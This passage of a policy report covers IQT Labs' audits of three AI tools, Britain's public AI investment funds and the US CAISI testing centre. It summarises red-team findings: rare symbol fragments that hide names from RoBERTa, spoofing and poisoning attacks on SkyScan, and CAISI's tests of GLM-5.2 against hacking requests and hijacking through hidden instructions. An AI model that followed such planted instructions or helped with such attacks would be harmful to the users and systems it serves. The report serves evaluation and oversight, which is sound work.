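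IQT Labs had worked with BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that specialises in AI risk, to collect 169 AI failures that the press reported between 1988 and 2021. About 95% involved no attacker. The true share could be lower, since successful attacks may be less likely to be reported, but the figure helps to explain why the auditors spent so much of their effort on ordinary mistakes by developers and users.

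### FakeFinder

FakeFinder combined six detection models that outsiders had built. Five were the winners of a Facebook competition that drew more than 35,000 entries. IQT Labs added the interface and the software that ran the models together. Brennen and Ashley audited FakeFinder between July and September 2021. They imagined its user as an intelligence analyst who had to sort through many found videos.

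The auditors' most useful conclusion was that every fake in the competition's training videos was a "face swap", in which one person's face appears on another person's body. Facebook had not told the competitors this. FakeFinder was therefore really a face-swap detector, but users would find no warning of this in its interface or documentation. An analyst might upload a video faked by another method, see a reassuring score and believe it. The auditors recommended making the detection criteria clearer in the interface.

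BNH.AI ran the bias tests, on two of the six models. The audit team took a small subset of the competition's videos and labelled the people in them by apparent race and sex. In their post on bias, Brennen and Ashley acknowledge that this labelling may have introduced a bias of its own. The main measure was the adverse impact ratio:

rate at which the model flags one group's videos as fake ÷ rate at which it flags the comparison group's videos as fake

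The comparison groups were White people and men. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Both models passed for every group except South Asian faces, and the auditors suspected that this exception was due to too few examples.

One model, NTech, flagged genuine videos of East Asian faces as fake at 6.44 times the rate for White faces. In a small sample, a few mistakes can produce a ratio like that, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But some real disparity is likely, because Facebook's researchers had already reported that the winning models did worse on people with darker skin.

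A model can pass the four-fifths test and still make such errors. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine videos of White people, and the same number of each for East Asian people. It catches 900 of the fakes in both groups, but wrongly flags 10 genuine videos of White people and 64 of East Asian people. The adverse impact ratio is 964 ÷ 910, or about 1.06, which is above the 0.8 threshold. That threshold catches a group whose videos the model flags too rarely, but this model flags East Asian people's videos too often. The auditors were right to look at error rates separately. They recommended testing the other four models and correcting the bias before anyone used FakeFinder for real decisions.

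Ashley and Brennen describe checking each software component against public lists of known security flaws. Ashley then read the source code line by line, which was slow but uncovered the worst flaw, one that let an outsider with no login run code on the system and potentially take it over. The team also found a way to access the detection models and their weights. Automated testing with malformed videos would have required the team to build its own tools, and the three-month limit ruled that out.

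The auditors advised the developers to warn existing users, repair the flaws and automate the tool's complicated setup. They also told organisations considering FakeFinder to treat it as a prototype, and to decide in advance how confident a prediction must be before anyone acts on it.

### RoBERTa

RoBERTa was a harder subject because it is only a model, which programmers build into other products. It has no interface and no set purpose. The auditors had to invent a use, so they imagined an analyst who wants a list of everyone named in a stack of documents. Missing a name could spoil an intelligence assessment. Eight people worked on this audit over several months, according to McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler, in *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?*

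Calix and Ben-Joseph describe in *Saisiyat is where it is at!* how the team tested whether the model found English names more reliably than others. The team took 13 classic novels in which every mention of a character was already marked, and replaced the names at random with names from another language. They then measured recall, the share of names that the model found, and divided it by the recall for English names. A ratio below four-fifths again counted as bias, so a model that found 90 of 100 English names would count as biased against Russian names if it found fewer than 72 of 100.

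The auditors expected to find bias but at first found none. Many languages scored slightly differently from English, but none crossed the threshold. They went through more than a dozen languages before recall fell below the threshold on Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in Taiwan.

Searching until something fails can expose weaknesses, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are. The follow-up experiment is more convincing. The auditors suspected that the model was recognising familiar fragments of names, so they took a rare three-character fragment from the Saisiyat names and attached it to names from other languages. Recall fell for all of those languages, whereas attaching "son", as in Peterson, raised it. The rare fragment consisted of punctuation marks, so the result may have more to do with odd characters than with Saisiyat. The weakness matters to an intelligence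 agency either way, because someone posting online could make a name harder for the software to find by adding a few symbols.

The auditors tried the same fragment on a related model that fills in blanks. They gave it sentences about a named person carefully holding something, let it supply the object, and had a second model score the finished sentence from -1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). With the fragment attached, the scores turned negative for names from almost every language except Indonesian. Even without it, Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names scored below zero. Calix and Ben-Joseph ask what would happen if a company used such a model to rank job applicants. They suggest adding "son" to names as a correction. This works in the experiment, but it would be odd to alter real people's records this way. The audit also produced Daisy Bell, a free tool that scans other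 public models for similar problems.

Security testing for the RoBERTa audit uncovered a flaw in Jupyter Notebook, a program that data scientists often use to run models. Ashley was trying to reproduce an old attack on the program and made a small mistake, which led him to a previously unknown way to expose hidden files, including one that held a password. According to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*, he reported the flaw privately and wrote the fix himself, and the problem was resolved in seven weeks. Millions of people used Jupyter Notebook, so this may have been the most valuable result of all three audits, although it revealed nothing about RoBERTa.

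The ethics portion went worst. In IQT Labs' account of the project, Brennen told the science writer Shannon Fischer that this part was like judging "the ethical implications of a hammer". The team decided it would probably audit complete tools in future.

### SkyScan

SkyScan is a complete tool that includes a moving camera. It picks up the radio signals that most aircraft use to broadcast their position, works out where to point the camera, takes a photograph and labels it with the aircraft's identity. The labelled pictures can then train another model to recognise aircraft, so nobody has to label thousands of images by hand.

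That saving creates a weakness, because nobody checks each label. If an attacker broadcasts a false identity, the system may file a picture under the wrong aircraft, and a model trained on enough such pictures will learn the mistake. In *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, Ashley, Brennen and colleagues report that they designed and carried out ten attacks, which included faking the aircraft signals and the GPS position, corrupting the training data, and fooling the finished model. They also considered the ethics of automatic labelling and whether the choice of what to photograph would bias a later model.

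The auditors' main finding was that hardware gives an attacker many more ways in. Two team members had to combine their skills to attack the radio equipment and the software together, so Brennen advises including people other than data scientists on an audit team. She also recommends checking everything around a model, since attackers usually take the easiest route. IQT Labs' documentation for an updated version of *SkyScan* warns that its messaging component has no security features and is unsuitable for production use. Users of that version are therefore told about its limitations, as FakeFinder's users were not.

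### Auditing one's own tools

IQT Labs built both FakeFinder and SkyScan, so if an auditor must be independent of the tool's maker, only the examination of RoBERTa qualifies as an audit. Brennen and Ashley acknowledged this for FakeFinder, calling their work an "internal audit".

The audits were still good practice. The auditors could read the code, interview the developers about the risks they had considered, and help them fix problems. They also publicly reported a severe flaw in their own organisation's product. Andrew Burt, a founder of BNH.AI, said that clients often resist audits but that IQT Labs welcomed every criticism. Burt's firm was advising IQT Labs at the time, so he was not a neutral source, but the published findings support his account.

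The two audits were still not independent. In-Q-Tel employed the auditors, chose the tools, scope and timetable, and decided what to publish. It could also criticise FakeFinder with little risk, because the tool was a free prototype and nobody stood to lose a sale. In-Q-Tel would have more to lose by publishing a damning report on a start-up in which it owned shares, but none of the three tools came from one. BNH.AI's outside bias tests made the audits somewhat more independent, but they covered only two models and relied on the audit team's labels. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Brennen co-wrote, acknowledges that a system's developers are the people most biased about what it can do.

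### Applying the methods to a closed frontier model

The IQT Labs auditors had the code and weights for the tools they examined. An agency that rents a frontier model usually has neither, but some of the methods would still work. The test that swaps names in a novel requires only the model's answers, so anyone with an ordinary account could run it. An agency can also draw up an ethical matrix for its own intended use and attack the software its staff use to reach the model.

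Other methods would fail on a closed product. Ashley could not have read its source code, and Brennen could not have discovered the face-swap problem without knowing what was in the training data. An outsider might notice that a closed detector missed certain fakes, but would struggle to explain why. RoBERTa also stayed the same throughout the audit, whereas a vendor can update a hosted model the week after a test. And the auditors never had to ask whether a tool could help someone make a weapon or could break into a network on its own, which are central questions for a frontier model.

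The labour required is another obstacle, since eight people worked for several months to produce findings about one family of models. Chadda and colleagues proposed turning each audit into a reusable test, which a trusted organisation would run on any similar product. The test data would stay secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. They rebuilt the name-recognition test this way and used it to compare three public models.

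Their system accepts closed models too, but the developer has to upload a packaged copy. A frontier developer would probably refuse to put its most valuable asset on someone else's computers. The tester could send the questions to the developer's servers instead, but that would reveal them to the developer.

### After 2023

In-Q-Tel appears to have published only three audits, none of a commercial frontier model. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides, still lists the same three case studies. The newer work in the slides concerns what to do after an AI system fails. It includes a 60-minute role-playing exercise and a 2024 guidebook, which advises organisations to plan, before they deploy a system, what they will do with it during the weeks it may take to find the cause of a failure. In-Q-Tel may have examined frontier models privately for its government customers.

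In-Q-Tel also announced an investment in Dreadnode, which helps customers evaluate and test models for offensive security (IQT, 2025). Under its October 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, In-Q-Tel will examine applied AI products, but these will be technical checks for a buyer.

The agencies still want tests of their own. In March 2026 the Pentagon, working with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked companies to propose software that could test any vendor's model against government standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The tests are to cover unclassified, secret and top-secret work and be hard for developers to game.

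## British public investment funds that take stakes in AI companies

Two British public funds buy shares in AI companies. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) dates from 2018 and backs technology that the armed forces and intelligence agencies might use, much as In-Q-Tel does in the United States. The Sovereign AI Fund, which began investing in April 2026, has the wider aim of helping AI companies start and grow in Britain so that the country depends less on foreign ones. The government also tests AI models through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and buys them for its departments.

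### The National Security Strategic Investment Fund

The British Business Bank, a government-owned development bank, launched the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) with £85 million. The fund can invest up to £330 million over the four financial years from 2026-27, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025). NSSIF looks for "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and security uses, and AI is one of its main areas.

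Several parts of government share control of NSSIF. The British Business Bank provides the investment platform and operational support, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set the fund's mandate, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament from November 2025. The business secretary is the bank's sole shareholder, but a predecessor undertook in the bank's *Shareholder Relationship Framework Document* to respect its operational independence.

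NSSIF invests directly by taking minority stakes on commercial terms alongside other investors, according to NSSIF's *Pathways*. It also puts money into private venture capital funds, whose managers choose the companies and hold the shares. This leaves the government with little influence over how those companies sell their products. By June 2023, the funds had invested £92 million of NSSIF's money in 217 companies, according to Parallel Parliament, or an average of about £424,000 each.

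The British Business Bank's *Applying for funding* offers the managers, as well as money, a "trusted two way dialogue" with NSSIF on technology challenges and investment opportunities. The dialogue may help the agencies learn about new products, but it could also give a few private firms an early idea of what the government wants to buy.

NSSIF's public description of its investments doesn't mention board seats, licences or rights to test products, though an investor on commercial terms would normally negotiate for some financial information. The government uses a separate contract to try a company's technology. NSSIF's *What we do* describes paid research programmes that connect companies with government users.

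### Who runs the Sovereign AI Fund

The Sovereign AI Fund, which is not itself a company, invests through British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company that NSSIF also uses for direct stakes, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) and the British Business Bank's *Co-investing in advanced technologies*. Companies House's *British Technology Investments Limited* records that it was incorporated in 2019 as a private company limited by guarantee, a type of company that has no shareholders.

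Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite. An investment committee, chaired by the fund's managing partner, a civil servant, makes individual investment decisions up to a set limit, which the minister did not specify in the answer. Ministers therefore don't choose the companies, although they announce the deals. The committee reports monthly to the company's board and to a separate strategy board.

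The government abolished DSIT in July 2026, three months after this arrangement began. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the new business department and the Cabinet Office now share the fund's governance. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds a post in both.

The fund started with £500 million. In the autumn 2026 Budget the Chancellor added £60 million for investments and £80 million for buying AI products, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. It is unclear how much of the total is available for buying shares. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, also described a £282 million offer of research support but did not specify whether it came out of the £500 million. If it did, £218 million of the original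 sum was left, enough for about 22 stakes of £10 million.

James Wise, the fund's chairman, responded to critics who expected bureaucracy with an account of a recent deal. The team met the founders on Monday, did its checks on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Founders will like this speed, but a day is not long to examine a new technology or find out who else has an interest in the company.

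### Shares and computing time

Sovereign AI mainly offers companies equity investment and free computing time. It says it invests £1 million to £10 million per investment on "market terms", from a company's earliest funding rounds to its growth stage. The companies it invests in also get visa decisions for foreign staff within a working day.

Computing time comes from the AI Research Resource, a national network of supercomputers. A start-up can get up to a million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. This is equivalent to running 1,000 chips for about six weeks, which is valuable to a small company but far less than a frontier developer uses to train its largest models. The fund chose the first six recipients through an open competition, based on strategic relevance, technical quality, growth potential and need for computing power. They included Cosine,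 which makes coding models for defence customers, and Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases.

Some of these companies gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments, which normally lets the holder take up an investment before the company can offer it to someone else. The government presents this as a way for the public to share in the value its computers create.

A right of first refusal is a weaker claim than a warrant, which fixes the price in advance. Suppose the free computing time helps a company's value rise from £20 million to £100 million. A warrant for 5% at the old price would let the fund pay £1 million for shares worth £5 million. With a right of first refusal at the market price, the fund would pay £5 million for them. The fund has not published the exact terms, so it may have negotiated better ones.

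### The stake in Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company trying to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of human data. Its founder, David Silver, used to lead research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Google DeepMind. The UK government confirmed the fund's investment in April 2026 in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*.

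The investment was part of a $1.1 billion funding round. The British Business Bank put in $20 million of its own through a subsidiary, British Patient Capital, and the private investors included Google, Nvidia and Sequoia. According to Simnett (2026), the round valued the company at $5.1 billion, so the bank's share is

$20 million ÷ $5.1 billion ≈ 0.39%.

Sovereign AI has not disclosed how much it invested. An investment of £10 million, the top of its usual range, would have bought about 0.26% of the company. The two public investors would then together own about 0.65% and would have supplied 3% of the money in the round. Even the fund's original £500 million would have bought about 13% of the company.

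The government says investment figures are commercially sensitive. That reason is not very convincing in Ineffable's case, because the British Business Bank published its own investment figure for the same round. The bank also said the deal did not imply that the UK government endorsed the company, but in the government's announcement the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, described Ineffable as "at the very frontier of AI".

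The benefits Sovereign AI lists, including capital, supercomputer access and visas, all go to Ineffable. Neither Sovereign AI's announcement nor the bank's mentions any right for the government to use or test what the company builds.

A £10 million investment buys a larger stake in a company with a lower valuation. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. The valuations of the other two companies come from the Cabinet Office's Fractile announcement and its *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Agon was the first company the two public funds backed together.

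| Company | What it makes | Valuation | Share that £10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from experience | $5.1 billion | 0.26% |
| Fractile | AI chips | Over £5 billion | Under 0.2% |
| Agon | Simulations for training and testing military AI | $450 million | About 3% |

### Investors from private venture capital

The Sovereign AI Fund's leaders come from venture capital, the industry it invests alongside. Suzanne Ashman, the managing partner, was previously a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Wise comes from Balderton Capital, another venture capital firm.

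There is a good case for hiring former partners in venture capital firms. They know how to value a young company, and a civil servant who had never done a deal might overpay. But they often keep a share of the profits from funds they helped to run, and a public investment can raise the value of a company that such a fund already has a stake in. Refusing to fund a competitor may also help that company, and this kind of conflict is much harder to spot.

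In May 2026 an MP asked what the government had done about Ashman's previous roles and personal connections. Narayan replied that Ashman had won a competition with more than 60 candidates, in which ministers played no part (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). She must stay out of decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. DSIT's most senior civil servant agreed these arrangements.

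Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) repeated these assurances in August. The declaration names no interests, so an outsider can't check whether Ashman has stayed out of the right decisions. It also does not state who chairs the investment committee in her absence, or whether she still sees the papers.

The UK government has published more detailed rules for at least one other outside adviser. It distinguishes financial interests from other kinds in those rules, and warns the adviser that the public may obtain information about potential conflicts under freedom of information law. Sovereign AI could publish Ashman's and Wise's holdings, or at least name the companies on which each must stand aside.

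### Owning, testing and buying from the same company

The government's own conflict of interest is harder to manage because, unlike an individual, it cannot withdraw from a decision. The July reorganisation moved AISI and responsibility for AI adoption in the civil service to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office therefore promotes the use of AI across government and houses the body that tests it, while sharing oversight of a fund with stakes in several AI companies.

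Suppose AISI tests a future Ineffable model and finds that it can help someone make a weapon. If publishing the result halved the value of a £10 million stake, the government would lose £5 million, which is trivial for a state. The embarrassment would probably matter more, because ministers have publicly called the fund a "bet on Britain". Officials may realise without being told that a bad report would be unwelcome.

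Other developers may also worry about their secrets. AISI examines models before release, and a company might hesitate to show its model to a government that owns shares in a competitor. Google's position is unusual because AISI tests its models and it has also invested in Ineffable alongside the government.

The fund's support for companies makes the roles harder to separate. At the fund's launch, the government promised to help companies with early sales to the public sector and with "independent product validation", but did not specify who would do the validation. If a public body does it, customers should know that the state also stands to profit from the product's success.

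This conflict is probably limited so far, because many companies in the fund's portfolio design chips or medicines rather than general-purpose models. But the safeguards announced for Ashman cover only her own interests. Whenever AISI publishes a result about a company the fund partly owns, it could disclose the state's shareholding and have an outside evaluator repeat the test. The government could also bar the fund's staff from seeing AISI's confidential findings and put the two bodies under different ministers.

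### Whether a stake secures access

The government argues that backing companies early will keep expertise and decision-making in Britain and reduce the country's reliance on a few foreign technology companies. A foreign supplier might withdraw a model by choice or on its own government's orders. A company with its staff and headquarters in London is easier for British ministers to reach, and public money may persuade it to stay there.

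Investing public money in a company does not by itself give the government control over it. Under British company law, a shareholder generally needs more than half the votes to choose the directors and more than a quarter to block a change to the company's constitution. An investor with a smaller holding can negotiate a veto, but one that supplies 1% of a funding round with many investors is unlikely to get it. The government could demand a "golden share", which lets its holder overrule certain decisions, but this might deter private investors and would be an unusual demand from a fund that advertises market terms.

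The government already has a stronger way to stop a foreign buyer from taking over an important company. Under the National Security and Investment Act, it can impose conditions on an acquisition, block it or unwind it without owning any shares, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions*. But the power applies to acquisitions, so it would not help a department whose British supplier refused to sell to it.

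The fund also defines a British company loosely. A company can qualify through its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff. Odyssey, one of the first six companies to receive computing time, also operates in California. Such a company may have to obey American rules on exports or customers even if the British state owns part of it.

For a department that wants to use a model, the contract and the way the vendor delivers the product matter more than the fund's shares in the vendor. Cosine's software can run entirely on a customer's own computers, which would make it much harder for Cosine to cut off than a service on Cosine's servers. But the department still needs a licence, and it could buy one whether or not the fund had invested.

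A stake may still be a good investment. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* links the policy to the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that the state should share in the profits when it takes early risks, so that a few great successes pay for the failures. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed the new Budget money but called it "modest by global AI investment standards".

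Of that £140 million, £80 million will go to the fund's procurement scheme. The government opened the scheme's first competitions in August 2026 with a budget of up to £100 million, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The competitions cover the health service, defence, efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* promises that suppliers will keep their intellectual property, so a department that wants to keep using a product after the trial will need a contract that gives it the right to do so.

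## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The American government's main AI testing body is a small office in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Five large developers have agreed to let it test their models before release. It does not regulate them and cannot make them change or delay a model.

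### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Most of the staff could also have been dismissed, but were not. Virtually all of them were still on probation, which made them easy to fire, and a memo from the government's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider firing such employees, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*.

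Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The Department of Commerce kept the centre inside NIST and told it to represent American interests abroad, including by resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that CAISI had become industry's main contact in government, whereas the institute's mission had included working with academics and civil society.

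The centre's third name follows an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's technical work has changed less, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on.

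Congress pays for the centre but has passed no law that establishes it or defines its duties. It has no legal existence apart from the department, so a commerce secretary can largely redefine it, as Lutnick did.

The department also wants the centre to promote the products it tests. In a presentation, NIST (2026) listed the "diffusion and adoption of AI" throughout the American economy among CAISI's focus areas, along with support for the adoption of American AI abroad. An unfavourable report on an American model would make adoption harder at home and abroad, so the centre has an organisational conflict of interest.

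### Agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main public account of the terms of the centre's agreements with developers. The centre may examine models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part. These two terms are useful because some of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer, for example about a chemical weapon, is secret. Experts from several agencies also give the centre regular feedback through the TRAINS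 Taskforce.

Microsoft said that under its agreement it will develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

NIST's announcement leaves out the terms that would show how strong the agreements are. It does not specify:

- how long before release a developer must hand over a model
- whether testers can see the weights or only send prompts
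- whether a developer must fix a fault, or delay a release, because of a finding
- whether a developer can edit or block a published result
- whether the agreements are legally binding, and how either side can leave.

The notice period may matter most, because testers who receive a model three days before its launch can run automated tests but can hardly spend months on it, as IQT Labs did with RoBERTa. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

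CAISI had little leverage, so the companies must have had other reasons to sign. They get free tests from people with access to secret information, and they may hope to avoid something stricter. The May announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory reviews before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, but the possibility of compulsory reviews would have given CAISI more leverage.

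### Testing a Chinese model, GLM-5.2

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published only a few of its evaluations. One of the most detailed, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test it.

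The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers. To check their setup, they repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. They then compared GLM-5.2 with American models on nine sets of problems in hacking, software, science and mathematics. The table gives six of the nine results, in per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

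| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
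| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics scores barely separate the models because they all answer nearly every question correctly. PortBench is more informative. CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so developers cannot train their models on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

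To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the students are models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI measures ability in points, scaled so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI gave 800 points to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to GPT-5.5. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

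By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was close to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. These figures are easy to understand, but they depend on the choice of tests, and a single overall score can hide the fact that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. CAISI reduces this second problem by calculating a separate score for hacking.

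CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards altogether, so these results set only a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it.

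For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer filters. It may have obtained these versions through its agreements. They still had the refusals that developers had trained into them, so the scores could understate what the models can do.

CAISI has published a finding that favours a Chinese model over an American one. When the centre reported on earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Lutnick declared in a NIST statement that "American AI dominates". But CAISI found in its 2026 evaluation that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. A critical report on an American developer would be a harder test of the centre's independence. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI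 may have found fewer vulnerabilities or reported them privately.

### Scale AI and the DualChem test

CAISSI also develops tests with outside organisations. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, published DualChem, the first test from a partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025. They work under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a company do joint research.

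DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

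The finding about refusals is more useful to a government than the accuracy figure. An accuracy of 67% does not show how much a novice could achieve with the model's help, because one wrong step may ruin a synthesis and a determined person may try again. Measuring that would require an experiment with people.

Scale has a commercial interest in the work. If agencies adopted its tests, Scale would find it easier to sell them more. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. Scale also has ties to the companies whose models it ranks. Meta, which makes its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. A company in this position could favour an owner or customer by choosing questions that suit their models or by showing them the questions early.

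There is no sign that Scale did either, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. But Scale keeps the questions secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they are fair. The federal purchasing rules on organisational conflicts of interest probably do not apply, because a joint research agreement is not a purchase. CAISI could reduce the problem by holding the questions itself, running the official tests and publishing Scale's interests alongside the results.

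NIST says the centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, on evaluating AI before agencies buy it.

### Movement between developers and the centre

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had earlier run an OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Kelly led the institute when it reached its first agreement with Anthropic, and she later joined the company.

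An official who hopes for a job with a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, which creates a potential conflict of interest. Reuters reported Kelly's move to Anthropic without suggesting that she had favoured the company. Banning such moves would make it hard for a small government office to recruit specialists, because they could never return to industry.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but Burns lasted four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Post's report that the government asked Burns to resign. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account, saying the department had decided to go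 in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

Tom's Hardware reported that Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. Selling or surrendering shares is the usual way to resolve a personal financial conflict, so such a conflict is unlikely to explain the removal. Officials may have worried that Burns would still sympathise with a former employer. They could have kept Burns away from decisions about Anthropic, but Anthropic is one of the five developers, so Burns would have missed an important part of the work.

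Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over CAISI in late April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The centre still had no permanent director in early November. The White House can object to an appointment even after the appointee has started work.

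### A small budget and a pause in publication

The centre relies almost entirely on federal money. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Transformer puts the total available at about $15 million, because the centre can also draw on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the British institute's annual budget at about eight times the $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times the $15 million, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The American centre's small budget makes it depend more on outside partners, other agencies and the developers' cooperation.

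In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put Executive Order 14409, the new order on early access to frontier models, into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers, but a summary with scores reveals much less.

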